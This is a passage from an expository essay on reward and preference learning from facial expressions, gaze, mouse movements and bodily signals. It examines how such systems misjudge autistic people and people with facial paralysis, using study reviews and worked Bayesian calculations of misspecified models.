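Cui and colleagues warned that EMPATHIC might behave unexpectedly with people poorly represented in the training data. They suggested that training it on each user could guard against this, but did not test the idea. Most of their participants were computer science students, with an average age of 20, and none was older than 28.

More varied participants would help, but several design choices would still cause problems. As part of its training, the network learned to detect seven gestures that had proved useful: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Someone with a completely paralysed face could make few of these besides nods and head shakes, and a version that used only head movements predicted rewards less well than the full network. EMPATHIC also ignored hands and voices, so it would miss a person with Moebius syndrome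 compensating through gesture or tone of voice, or an excited autistic child flapping their hands.

The researchers also tried training a network directly on the video, without OpenFace, but it learned almost nothing. They suspected that a main reason was the network's size, which made an extensive search for good settings impractical, so they had to tune it by hand. They may also have had too little data. EMPATHIC therefore depended on a ready-made program to measure faces, and any mistakes that program made with unusual faces would carry over. OpenFace's output did indicate whether it had found a face, so the network could in principle distinguish a missing face from a still one, but only if the training recordings contained enough missing faces to learn from.

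The network's output for a permanently still face depends on when its 17 participants kept still. If they did so equally often after every reward, a still face would give the agent no information and do no harm. If they kept still mostly after losing $1, the network would give −1 the highest probability after every event. Since each ranking assigns −1 to exactly one kind of object, the agent would tend to assign it to whichever kind it encountered most often, so its estimate of what the person wanted would depend on its own driving.

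The network examined only a short period after each event, so it could also miss slow reactions. This is probably a smaller problem for autistic people as a group, since Trevisan's pooled studies found no clear difference in their reaction times.

### Learning to play Mario from faces

A much larger study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, also 2020), used people's own verdicts as labels instead of money. It used TAMER, an older method in which a person trains an agent by pressing one key for approval (+1) and another for disapproval (−1).

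A TAMER agent learns to predict R(s, a), the reward a person will give for action a in situation s. In the basic version, the agent responds to a reward h by changing its prediction in proportion to the error, h − R(s, a). Because people take a moment to respond, TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over the agent's recent actions. In this study, the agent chose the action with the highest predicted reward.

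Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam and kept the data from 498. Each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros while a camera filmed their face. The researchers told some participants that their facial expressions would also train the agent, although it learned only from their key presses. They also showed some participants how their agent ranked against those of friends or relatives in the same room.

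A neural network then predicted which key a person had pressed from the two seconds of video around the press. The researchers tested it only on people whose videos it had not been trained on. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Condition | Approval | Disapproval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62 | 69 | 66 |
| Told that faces would count | 65 | 73 | 70 |
| Competing | 75 | 70 | 73 |
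| Competing and told that faces would count | 79 | 75 | 78 |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. The first condition is the most similar to using a household robot, because nobody had asked the participants to use their faces and they were not competing. In that condition, the network mistook 38% of approvals for disapproval. It was most accurate when people moved their faces most, so its best results are of little use to someone who cannot exaggerate a smile.

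Li and colleagues next simulated what would have happened if the agent had learned from the network's predictions instead of the key presses. In the first three conditions, the agent did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 if the network had identified every key correctly. The network also had an easier task than a household robot would, because it classified only moments when a person had pressed a key and never had to detect whether they were reacting to the agent.

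The researchers discarded the face recordings of 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum. A robot that watches its user eat would have to cope with chewing. The researchers also warped every remaining face to fit an average face shape. If one side of a person's face is paralysed, this could move a drooping corner of the mouth to its typical position and hide how the person's expression differed from the average. Li and colleagues suggest that interaction through facial expressions could help autistic children, but they report no separate results for autistic people.

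### Faces in more recent systems

Researchers who continued this work found that strong reactions often had nothing to do with the agent. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, describes an experiment in which people played Space Invaders with an agent. Her team could use the players' facial reactions, gaze and head position to predict "decently well" which of the agent's behaviours they preferred. But one player who looked confused and upset was reacting to losing a life, not to anything the agent had done. Candon concluded that using this kind of feedback alone was "just so hard".

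Qiping Zhang, one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors, later co-wrote *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The system in that study inferred people's preferences from what they did while making pizza with a robot and from any feedback they gave by pressing buttons, rather than from their faces.

Other researchers still use faces, but to detect a robot's mistakes, which is easier than learning what a person values. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and programmed it to make occasional errors, such as brewing coffee without a cup. The 49 participants reacted to about 98% of the 43 errors. They also reacted to their phones and to one another, and they laughed at 35% of the errors. A robot that took laughter as approval might learn to repeat those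 errors.

For *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues used neckband cameras to film 30 people from below as they watched videos of people and robots, some of which showed failures. To calibrate the system, participants spent about five minutes copying movements such as raising their eyebrows, a step that someone with Moebius syndrome could not complete. The researchers excluded five participants because of technical problems or poor data, including one whose head moved erratically during calibration. The system worked best when it had already trained on the same person.

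Some systems learn from signals other than faces. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned from people's brain signals about as well as it did from detailed programmed rewards. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Brain signals could avoid the need to read a paralysed face, but people would have to wear a sensor. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice assistant that learns from users' reactions, with the slogan "Optimize for happiness". If it took a flat voice as a sign of displeasure, it could misjudge many people with Parkinson's disease.

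### Training language models from eye and mouse movements

Researchers have also applied this approach to chatbots, whose users rarely rate answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues had 59 online workers ask chatbots questions and say which of two answers they preferred. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

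A classifier then predicted the workers' preferences from features such as how long they spent on each answer and how much of it they read. Chang and colleagues used these predictions to train eight small language models with a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Another language model scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

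| Evidence of preference | Accuracy of predictions | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | not applicable | 0.11 |

An accuracy of 64% is modest when guessing would achieve about 50%. Mouse movements produced the largest improvement, probably because people have to scroll through long answers to read them, while webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Mouse movements were also more useful than the workers' stated preferences, but this does not show that they are a better guide to what people prefer. The stated preferences came without a measure of confidence, so the researchers had to use a different training method for them.

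*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* reports a related result for pictures, as its title indicates.

Chang and colleagues' classifier relies on people's tendency to spend longer on answers they like and to read them to the end. It is in effect another expression model, based on reading instead of smiling. The workers' reading styles varied a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some reread earlier parts and some barely read the answers.

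The researchers also checked the quality of the gaze data. Workers had to keep their heads inside a green box on the screen and reach 70% accuracy in calibration. Of the 83 who took part, 39 fell below thresholds for how much of their gaze landed on the answers or how much of the text they viewed. The researchers also examined the workers' written summaries, then removed 24 people.

None of these studies of faces, gaze or mouse movements appears to report separate results for disabled participants, so conclusions about how gaze-based systems would work for them are inferences. An autistic person who reads every answer to the end, whether or not they like it, would appear to like them all. Someone with Moebius syndrome may be unable to move their eyes sideways and have to turn their head to follow a line of text. They might then fail the calibration, or the software might misjudge which words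 they were reading. Mouse movements would probably be better evidence for that reader, although someone who navigates with a keyboard would produce none.

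## What a reaction-reading learner would conclude: a worked calculation

Nobody appears to have measured how often a deployed reaction-reading system misjudges autistic people or people with facial paralysis. Cui and colleagues, for instance, reported no EMPATHIC results for either group. A small calculation can still show which mistakes to expect and whether more meals would correct them. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real person or product.

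### Does the user like the curry?

Suppose the dinner robot has to decide whether its user likes or dislikes the curry, and starts at even odds. After each serving, its software reads the user's reaction as either "happy" or "not happy". The robot expects a happy reading 88% of the time if the user likes the curry and 10% of the time if they don't. The 88% is how often non-autistic judges recognised happiness posed by non-autistic people in Brewer and colleagues' standard condition, and the 10% is an assumption.

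Each reading multiplies the odds that the user likes the curry:

- happy: 0.88 / 0.10 = 8.8
- not happy: 0.12 / 0.90 = 0.133

Taking natural logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and the unit of evidence is then called a nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.00 nats. A happy reading adds ln 8.8 = 2.175 nats in favour of liking, and any other reading subtracts 2.015. If the user likes the curry and truly produces happy readings at a rate r, the average evidence per serving is:

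r × 2.175 − (1 − r) × 2.015

The table applies this formula to three users who all like the curry. The first user's rate matches the robot's assumption. The second has a rate of 67%, the figure for happiness posed by autistic people in the same experiment. The third, whose face seldom moves, has an assumed rate of 15%. The last two columns give the chance that, after exactly four servings, the robot assigns odds of at least 20 to 1 to the right answer and to the wrong answer, respectively.

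| True rate | Average evidence per serving, in nats | Servings needed for 20 to 1 | Sure and right after four | Sure and wrong after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.914 − 0.242 = +1.67 | 1.8 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 67% | 1.457 − 0.665 = +0.79 | 3.8 | 60% | 11% |
| 15% | 0.326 − 1.713 = −1.39 | 2.2, for the wrong answer | 1% | 89% |

For the second user, the robot needs about four servings instead of two, and will usually reach the right answer if it keeps going. But if it stops after four, it will be confident in the wrong answer about one time in nine. At odds of 20 to 1, it would calculate its chance of error as no more than one in 21.

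For the third user, more servings make the robot more confident in the wrong answer. It reaches odds of 20 to 1 for that answer almost as quickly as it does for the right answer with the first user. After ten servings, the robot's odds are typically about a million to one that this person dislikes a dish they in fact like.

The average evidence changes sign where r × 2.175 equals (1 − r) × 2.015, at a true rate r of about 48%. Extra servings help above that rate and do harm below it.

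The threshold depends on both of the robot's assumptions. If the robot assumed a happy reading 30% of the time when people dislike a dish, to allow for polite smiles, the threshold would rise to 62%. Each serving would then give only 0.14 nats of evidence for the user with a rate of 67%, and the robot would need about 22 servings to be sure. The 88% is probably too high for a meal, because it comes from people who were trying to look happy. If the robot instead assumed that people look happy 40% of the time when they like their food, and kept the 10% for food they dislike, the threshold would fall to 23%. The robot would still reach the wrong conclusion about the user with a rate of 15%, but after about 22 servings instead of two.

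### Why more servings make it worse

A statistical model is misspecified when none of its settings matches how the data arise. The robot's model is misspecified for the third user, whose true rate is 15%, because its only settings are 88% and 10%. The usual measure of this mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per observation that would favour the true probabilities over the assumed ones. It is 1.40 nats for the 88% setting and only 0.01 nats for the 10% setting. The difference is the 1.39 nats that the robot gains, on average, for the wrong answer at each serving. The robot therefore settles on the 10% setting, which better predicts the user's face but is labelled "dislikes".

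Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed more generally that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model concentrates its belief near the option with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews this work and notes that more data will reduce the effect of a bad prior but generally won't fix a bad model.

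One common remedy is to give the evidence less weight. The learner raises the probability of the data to a power w below one, called the learning rate, so that each nat of evidence counts as w nats. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half the points lay exactly on the true line and the rest were scattered around it. An ordinary Bayesian learner, which assumed the same scatter everywhere, assigned high probability to needlessly complicated curves. In one example, a learning rate of about 0.4 largely fixed the problem.

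Lowering the learning rate would delay the robot's mistake but not prevent it, because no positive rate changes the sign of the evidence. With w = 0.4, each of the third user's servings would supply −0.55 nats instead of −1.39, so the robot would need about five servings instead of two to become sure of the wrong answer. The delay is useful if something else corrects the mistake in the meantime.

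If the robot knew the third user's true rate, a happy reading would favour liking by only 0.15 to 0.10, and a still face would count very slightly against it (0.85 to 0.90). The evidence for liking would average +0.012 nats per serving, so the robot would need about 245 servings to reach odds of 20 to 1. This user's face contains almost no information about the curry, so a robot with a correct model would remain uncertain rather than reach the wrong conclusion.

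Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar contrast when they simulated people who choose irrationally. Learners given the correct model of the irrationality inferred rewards somewhat better or worse depending on its kind. Learners that wrongly assumed a standard model did much worse, by a margin far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted simulated person headed for a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away. A learner that assumed they could see both would conclude that the nearby reward was not much worse than the distant one.

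### Starting from the wrong belief

A wrong prior adds a fixed amount to the evidence the robot needs. Suppose it starts at 20 to 1 against the user liking the curry, perhaps because few of its previous users did. It is then about 3 nats below even odds and needs about 6 nats to reach 20 to 1 in favour. That takes about four servings with the first user instead of two, and about eight with the second instead of four. With the third user, even a prior of 20 to 1 in favour of the truth gives little protection. The robot would be back at even odds after about two servings and at 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer after about four.

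Psychologists have studied wrong priors by asking people to guess what others like and then telling them the answer. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms of social inferences in typical and autistic adolescents*, Rosenblau, Korn and colleagues (2019) describe their version for teenagers. While in a brain scanner, 20 autistic and 26 non-autistic adolescents guessed how much three other young people liked various activities, clothes and foods. For each person, they guessed ratings of 40 items on a scale from 1 to 10. After every guess, they saw the person's real rating, which they could use to improve later guesses.

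The researchers fitted several formulas to the guesses. In the simplest, called "no-learning", participants' guesses depend only on their own tastes:

guess = b₀ + b₁ × own rating

The most elaborate combines what peers like on average with what the participant has learned about this person:

next guess = γ × (current guess + α × error × similarity) + (1 − γ) × average peer rating

The error is the real rating minus the guess, and the learning rate α determines how far each error changes later guesses. (α is unrelated to the power w above.) Similarity is the correlation between people's ratings of the two items, so finding out that someone loves sushi would change the next guess about prawns more than one about skateboards. The weight γ sets the balance between learning and the average, which serves as the prior.

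The elaborate formula best described the non-autistic group, and the no-learning formula best described the autistic group. Rosenblau and colleagues concluded that autistic adolescents rely only on their own preferences. But both groups had a median error of 2.49 points, and their errors fell by a similar amount during the task, which is hard to reconcile with one group not learning. A second statistical comparison, which allowed for individuals using different strategies, did not conclusively show that the groups differed.

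Autistic people are also not alone in starting from their own tastes. According to research summarised in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, people in general use their own preferences as a prior for other people's, and the influence tends to persist despite contrary evidence.

### The 2026 preference-learning experiments

Shannon Cahalan, Rosenblau and colleagues tested the idea again with far more people. They published the results in *Nature Mental Health* in June 2026, after releasing them as the preprint *Rethinking the double empathy problem*. Autistic adolescents' tastes varied more than other people's, and both autistic and non-autistic learners were less accurate about those tastes. Dolan (2026) reported the main claim under the headline *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*.

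In the first of three experiments, 228 non-autistic adults, 125 non-autistic adolescents and 255 autistic adolescents rated 120 foods and activities on a six-point scale of emoji faces. The autistic adolescents tended to like sweets and art supplies more than the other groups did, and vegetables and fitness equipment less.

The other two experiments were guessing games with feedback. The table shows who guessed whose preferences.

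| Learners | Guessed about non-autistic adolescents | Guessed about autistic adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 98 | 93 |
| Autistic adolescents | 83 | 119 |

None of the learners knew whether the person they were learning about was autistic. The adults' errors about autistic adolescents started higher and then fell steadily. The same kind of formula, which used fine-grained similarities between items, best described how both groups learned, so the larger study did not confirm that autistic adolescents rely only on their own tastes. The autistic adolescents started from what autistic people tend to like, but this did not make them more accurate about other autistic people.

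We would expect larger errors about autistic adolescents if the prior were the main problem. These figures are again invented. If 90% of a group likes sweets, a learner can start at 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats, which is more than the evidence from one serving with the robot's first user. If only 60% of a group likes them, the learner starts with 0.4 nats, or about a quarter of a serving's evidence. A learner that applies the first group's prior to the second will also start at 9 to 1 against the truth for four people in ten.

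Autistic adolescents may be easier to learn about in another respect. Dolan reports that their ratings tended to follow broad categories, so an adolescent who strongly liked one kind of fast food usually felt much the same about the rest. A learner that used this pattern might start out knowing little about what an autistic user likes, but it could infer more from each preference it discovered. If the user liked one curry, it could reasonably try several others. The participants' fine-grained strategy may have underused this pattern.

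The experiments support the claim about unpredictable preferences better than the claim about flawed learning. Autistic adolescents with more autistic traits updated their guesses more slowly, and those with more rigid behaviour made larger errors. The non-autistic learners were adults, so the age difference could have hidden or exaggerated differences in how the groups learn.

More importantly for reaction-reading, participants saw the true rating after every guess and never had to interpret a face. The experiments therefore isolate the prior, and cannot show how much everyday misunderstanding comes from unexpected tastes and how much from misread expressions. The dinner robot would get the same feedback as these participants only if its user rated every dish.

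The preprint concludes that the results contradict the double empathy problem, but George Washington University's press release, *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), presents them as new evidence for it. The press release uses a looser version of the theory, in which misunderstandings arise because autistic and non-autistic people interpret the social world differently. Livingston and colleagues complained about this kind of ambiguity.

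### How accurate must a model of people be?

No expression model will be perfect, so designers need to know how much error they can tolerate. Researchers have studied this for systems that infer rewards from people's actions, and some of their results apply by analogy to facial expressions.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues changed the probabilities of exactly the actions that the learner observed. They consider it unlikely that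 a person would differ from the model in this way in practice.

The encouraging result limits the average error:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence of the model from the person

The rewards here are the numbers that define a reward function. Under this limit, halving the model's error halves the largest possible average squared error in the reward. The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a positive amount c as the reward changes. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again.

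Facial expressions could break this condition. Someone might keep a still face over a dull dish, smile at a pleasant one and go still again over one so good that it absorbs them. Stillness would become less likely and then more likely as the food improved. On a completely paralysed face, stillness is certain whatever the food is like, so its probability doesn't curve, c is zero and the result sets no limit on the error.

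The size of the model's error matters too. In the worked example, the robot's assumption of 88% diverges by 0.15 nats from the second user's behaviour and by 1.40 nats from the third's. Hong and colleagues' optimism applies best to people like the second user, for whom the model is somewhat wrong and modest improvements should help.

They also tested their theory with a computer game in which a player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner has to infer the pad's position. Ten people played, and most failed to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed skilled flying could mistake the place where they crashed for the place where they wanted to land, much as the robot treats what a person's face can do as evidence of what the person feels. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers made the assumed model more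 like the real players. However, they combined all ten people's play into one model, so the test does not show what happens when a player differs greatly from the rest.

### When the ranking survives

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask a stricter question. They want to know when a learner with unlimited data and a wrong model will still rank every possible way of behaving correctly. A common model of human choice, called Boltzmann rationality, is:

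P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The higher a person's β, the more often they take the best action, and with a β near zero they choose almost at random. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using this model is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right if its only mistake is the value of β, but not if it makes any other mistake. If it only has to identify the best behaviour, it can tolerate many more errors, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee under any error.

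Skalse and Abate's results sound more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues', especially about people who are short-sighted. Skalse and Abate find that a learner with the wrong estimate of how much someone discounts the future isn't guaranteed to find even the best behaviour, while Hong and colleagues show that a small mistake in this discount rate causes only a limited error. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require an exact match, while Hong and colleagues allow the answer to be slightly off. Skalse and Abate also expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results.

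A wrong β has much the same effect as a muted face. If someone's smiles are all a fifth as strong as the robot expects, the robot will underestimate how much they like every dish but still rank the dishes correctly. Something similar happens with the third user in the worked example. If they produce happy readings for 15% of servings of the curry, which they like, and 10% of servings of the stew, which they dislike, the robot's evidence averages −1.39 nats for the curry and −1.60 for the stew. The robot will conclude that they dislike both, but the curry will on average score slightly higher. The difference is so small that the robot would need hundreds of servings of each dish to detect it reliably.

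If the same person smiled politely at food they disliked and went still over food they loved, the robot would rank the dishes backwards.

### Adding up several people

A muted face causes a further error when the robot has to choose one dish for several people. Suppose the robot measures how much each of three dinner guests values a dish, on a scale from 0 to 1. One guest values the stew at 0.9 and shows all of it. The other two each value the curry at 1.0 but show only 0.2. To keep the sums simple, each guest values the other dish at 0.

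| | Stew (A) | Curry (B) |
|---|---|---|
| What the guests' faces show | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| What the guests value | 0.9 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |

The robot adds up the reactions it reads from the guests' faces and serves the stew, although the curry is worth more than twice as much to the group. It has correctly identified every guest's favourite, and a simple vote would have chosen the curry by two to one. The mistake comes entirely from treating different people's expressions as though they were on the same scale.

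In general, if person i values a dish at vᵢ and shows a fraction cᵢ of that value, the robot maximises the sum of cᵢ × vᵢ instead of the sum of vᵢ, so it gives more weight to the preferences of more expressive people. In this example, the robot would keep giving the one expressive guest their stew until five guests with muted faces wanted the curry.

The example assumes that we can compare how much different people value a dish, which philosophers and economists dispute. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning doesn't settle whose rewards to learn or how to combine different people's values. But averaging people's reactions is already a choice about how to combine their values, and it gives expressive people more influence. When Cui and colleagues ranked robot arm movements by averaging scores from participants' faces, those whose faces varied most could have had the most effect on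 the ranking.

Averaging over more meals would not help, because the two quiet guests would show about 0.2 every time. The robot would also get no obvious sign of its mistake, because the guest who reacts most visibly would be the one who got what they wanted.

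## Correcting the learner: calibration, other signals, choices and questions

A robot that misreads its user could learn how that user reacts, or look for evidence outside the face. Each remedy requires something that some users cannot provide.

### Learning one person's reactions

Calibration means fitting an expression model to a particular person or group. To calibrate itself to one user, the dinner robot has to record their reactions when their preferences are already known. Otherwise it can't separate their tastes from their expressiveness. Suppose it serves many dishes once each and gets a happy reading for 15% of them. The user might like everything and seldom smile. But the robot would get the same 15% from someone who liked only about one dish in 16 and matched its original assumptions, which were happy readings for 88% of the food they like and 10% of the food they dislike.

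Cui and colleagues created such moments for EMPATHIC by paying people according to how well the taxi did. They expected a single reaction mapping to be useful for most people, but expected training on a specific user to work better. A household robot could use dishes its user has already named as favourites and others the user is known to avoid.

The table covers two users from the worked calculation, both of whom like the curry. Its figures hold if calibration gives the robot exactly the right rates, including the 10% rate for disliked food. "Sure" means odds of at least 20 to 1 after four servings.

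| User's true rate of happy readings | Robot | Average evidence per serving, in nats | Sure and right | Sure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | uncalibrated | +0.79 | 60% | 11% |
| 67% | calibrated | +0.94 | 60% | 1% |
| 15% | uncalibrated | −1.39 | 1% | 89% |
| 15% | calibrated | +0.012 | 0% | 0% |

Calibration removes nearly all the confident mistakes, but it doesn't add information. The user with a rate of 15% still provides only 0.012 nats per serving, so the robot needs about 245 servings to reach odds of 20 to 1. If it serves curry once a week, that will take nearly five years.

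Even this is optimistic, because the robot has to learn the two rates first. It would need about 680 servings of food the user likes and 680 of food they dislike to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 10% at the usual statistical threshold. If it calibrated itself on 20 of each, 23% of the time it would get more happy readings for the disliked food, and would then treat this user's smiles as signs of dislike.

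This user's reactions are hard to interpret because they are so alike for good and bad food. Rare reactions can be very informative if they hardly ever occur at other times, as in a study of nine autistic boys aged three to six. Ramey, Healy and McEnaney (2022), in *Defining and Measuring Indices of Happiness and Unhappiness in Children*, asked a parent, a teacher and a teaching assistant how each boy behaved when happy or unhappy, and which situations made him feel that way. They kept the signs that at least two of the adults named. They then filmed each boy in five-minute sessions of both happy and unhappy situations and counted the ten-second intervals that contained any of his signs.

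One boy, whom the researchers call Louis, showed a sign of happiness in only 22.9% of the intervals when he had an iPad or a balloon to play with, compared with 2.4% when he was working on difficult tasks. An observer who knew these rates would gain about 0.33 nats of evidence from each interval of play, and could reach odds of 20 to 1 in a minute and a half if the intervals were independent. Neighbouring intervals probably aren't, so it would take somewhat longer.

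Eight of the nine boys showed more of their signs of happiness in the situations the adults had called happy. Signs of unhappiness were much rarer. Six boys showed them in less than 10% of intervals even in the "unhappy" sessions, so an observer relying on visible distress would usually have missed that a boy was in a situation he was thought to dislike.

This is good evidence that familiar adults can name signs that vary with the situation, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the same adults chose both the signs and the situations. Some signs may also have depended on the activity. For example, running and jumping counted as signs of happiness for a boy whose happy sessions took place in a playroom with music, where it is easier to run and jump whatever his mood.

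Calibration also requires examples of things the person dislikes, which raises an ethical problem. Ramey and colleagues kept the unhappy sessions short and set rules for stopping them early. Two of the boys were twins who each became upset when the other cried, but the researchers did not use this situation because they were unwilling to make either boy cry.

### Group models and diagnoses

A model fitted to a group needs no such sessions with the user. It works to the extent that members of the group differ from other people in the same way. This seems to be partly true of facial palsy, where retraining software on patients' images made it much more accurate. Ramey and colleagues' lists suggest that a group model would work badly for young autistic children's vocal and bodily signs. Hand-flapping was a sign of happiness for one boy and unhappiness for another. Wordless sounds counted as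 happiness for one of the identical twins and unhappiness for the other. A group model that averaged these boys would treat flapping and wordless sounds as signs of neither emotion.

To use a group model, the robot also has to identify who belongs to the group. If it tries to infer autism from behaviour, it will mislabel many people because autism is fairly uncommon. Suppose its detector correctly flags 80% of autistic people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, of whom about 30 are autistic, it would flag 24 autistic people and 97 others. About four in five people given the "autistic" model would not be autistic. The robot would also have guessed at private medical information without asking.

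Alternatively, users could disclose a diagnosis, but some autistic people have none, others won't want to share theirs with a kitchen robot, and alexithymia isn't a diagnosis. A question about the face may be more useful, such as "Do people often misread your expression?" Someone with facial paralysis could easily answer it and show the robot how far their face moves, but a person who has never realised that others misread them couldn't answer it accurately.

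The data for a group model may also describe only part of the group. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviewed studies of robots and autistic people. Most of the studies did not report their participants' gender, and only 12 of those that did had a gender mix representative of autistic people. Most also left autistic people out of the design stage.

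### Voices, gestures and bodily signals

A robot could add microphones, body tracking or a wristband. Voice and gesture can help greatly when only the face is still, as with Moebius syndrome, but much less with Parkinson's disease, which often reduces them too. These signals also need calibrating, as the twins' wordless sounds show.

Bodily signals are attractive because they don't depend on facial muscles. But many of them, such as skin conductance, measure arousal (how activated the body is), which both delight and disgust can raise. If a raised reading is equally likely whether the user loves or hates the curry, it doesn't change the odds that they like it. A hot curry can also make people sweat whether they like it or not.

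Recordings from everyday life confirm that raised arousal does not by itself indicate distress. *Electrodermal Activity, Behavior, and Context in Autistic People with High Support Needs* (2026) analyses up to ten days of skin conductance from each of 57 people at two specialised services. The patterns varied substantially between people and within the same person. To interpret a raised reading, staff also had to consider what the person was doing and what was happening around them.

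Researchers therefore combine arousal with signals that might show whether a feeling is pleasant. Herbuela and Nagai (2025), in *Realtime Multimodal Emotion Estimation using Behavioral and Neurophysiological Data*, describe a system that uses brain activity, heart signals, skin conductance, facial expressions and speech to estimate a person's arousal and valence (how pleasant the feeling is) from moment to moment. They demonstrate it with people watching videos and having partly scripted conversations, and intend it to support neurodiverse users among others. The demonstration doesn't establish how often the valence estimates are right.

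The most relevant accuracy figures come from a 2008 study described in *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors*, a 2025 review of research on autistic people. The study's classifiers used heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and skin temperature to identify liking with 85% accuracy, engagement with 84.3% and anxiety with 79.5%. The dinner robot needs to detect liking, but the study is old and had only six participants.

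Newer results are stronger for predicting behaviour than for identifying preferences. According to *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents* (2026), researchers have predicted aggression in autistic children one minute in advance from three minutes of sensor data. Such a warning could help a carer calm the situation, but it doesn't reveal what the child wants. The 2025 review describes a more modest proposal, which is to find the trigger by looking at what was happening when the signal began to change.

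Adding sensors also doesn't solve the problem of unreliable labels. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* (2025), which combines facial expressions with bodily signals from autistic children, notes that very few studies have tried to recognise these children's emotions, partly because their expressions may be atypical or ambiguous and annotators label them inconsistently. If annotators mistake a child's excitement for distress, a network trained on their labels will learn to classify both the child's expression and heartbeat as distress.

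### Letting people choose

Clinicians who work with people who don't speak have long had a method, the preference assessment, that avoids reading emotions. In *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification*, Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1996) used it with six children and teenagers who had severe or profound intellectual disabilities and little or no speech.

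A therapist placed two items 0.7 metres apart in front of the child. If the child reached for, pointed at, looked at or moved towards one item, the therapist let them have it for five seconds and removed the other. If the child did nothing, the therapist let them try both items and offered the pair again. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 items required 120 choices and took about an hour. The items a child chose most often ranked highest.

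Before each assessment, the child's main caregiver, usually their mother, had ranked the same items by how much they thought the child would like them. For a standard set, which included a mirror, juice and an ice pack, the caregivers' rankings correlated only 0.19 with the children's choices, which was not significant. For items that the caregivers had suggested themselves, the correlation was 0.32 (p < 0.005). At 0.32, a caregiver would put roughly six out of ten pairs of items in the right order, compared with five for guessing.

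Caregivers were more useful for suggesting what to offer. Fisher and colleagues let five of the children choose between their favourite from the standard set and their favourite from the caregiver's list. Although some varied from session to session, all five mostly chose the item from the caregiver's list. A robot could similarly ask a relative which dishes to try and let the user choose.

Carers' opinions match people's choices better in some groups. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* (2026), three of four participants had named aloud the activity that turned out to be their favourite in the assessment, and carers named mostly the same activities as the participants did. But one woman's top choice was a puzzle, which neither she nor her carers had mentioned.

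Choices can also test whether supposed signs of happiness are right. Ramey and colleagues describe an earlier study of autistic adults who spoke very little. In that study, Parsons and colleagues identified each person's signs of happiness, then offered a choice between that person's "happy" and "unhappy" situations. Every participant consistently chose the happy one. This is better evidence than a carer's opinion alone, although choosing a favourite activity over a disliked one is much easier than choosing between two pleasant dishes.

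### When choices mislead

A choice shows which option a person prefers, not whether they like it. Someone who dislikes both the stew and the curry must still pick one if the robot offers nothing else. This matters for robots that learn from everyday behaviour, because other people often decide what the options are. *The Importance of Self-Determination to the Quality of Life* cites a US survey of more than 4,500 people with intellectual disabilities, who had little choice about almost anything, including whom they lived with and where they worked or ate. A learner that watched them eat the same lunch every day could conclude that they liked it when an institution had chosen it for them.

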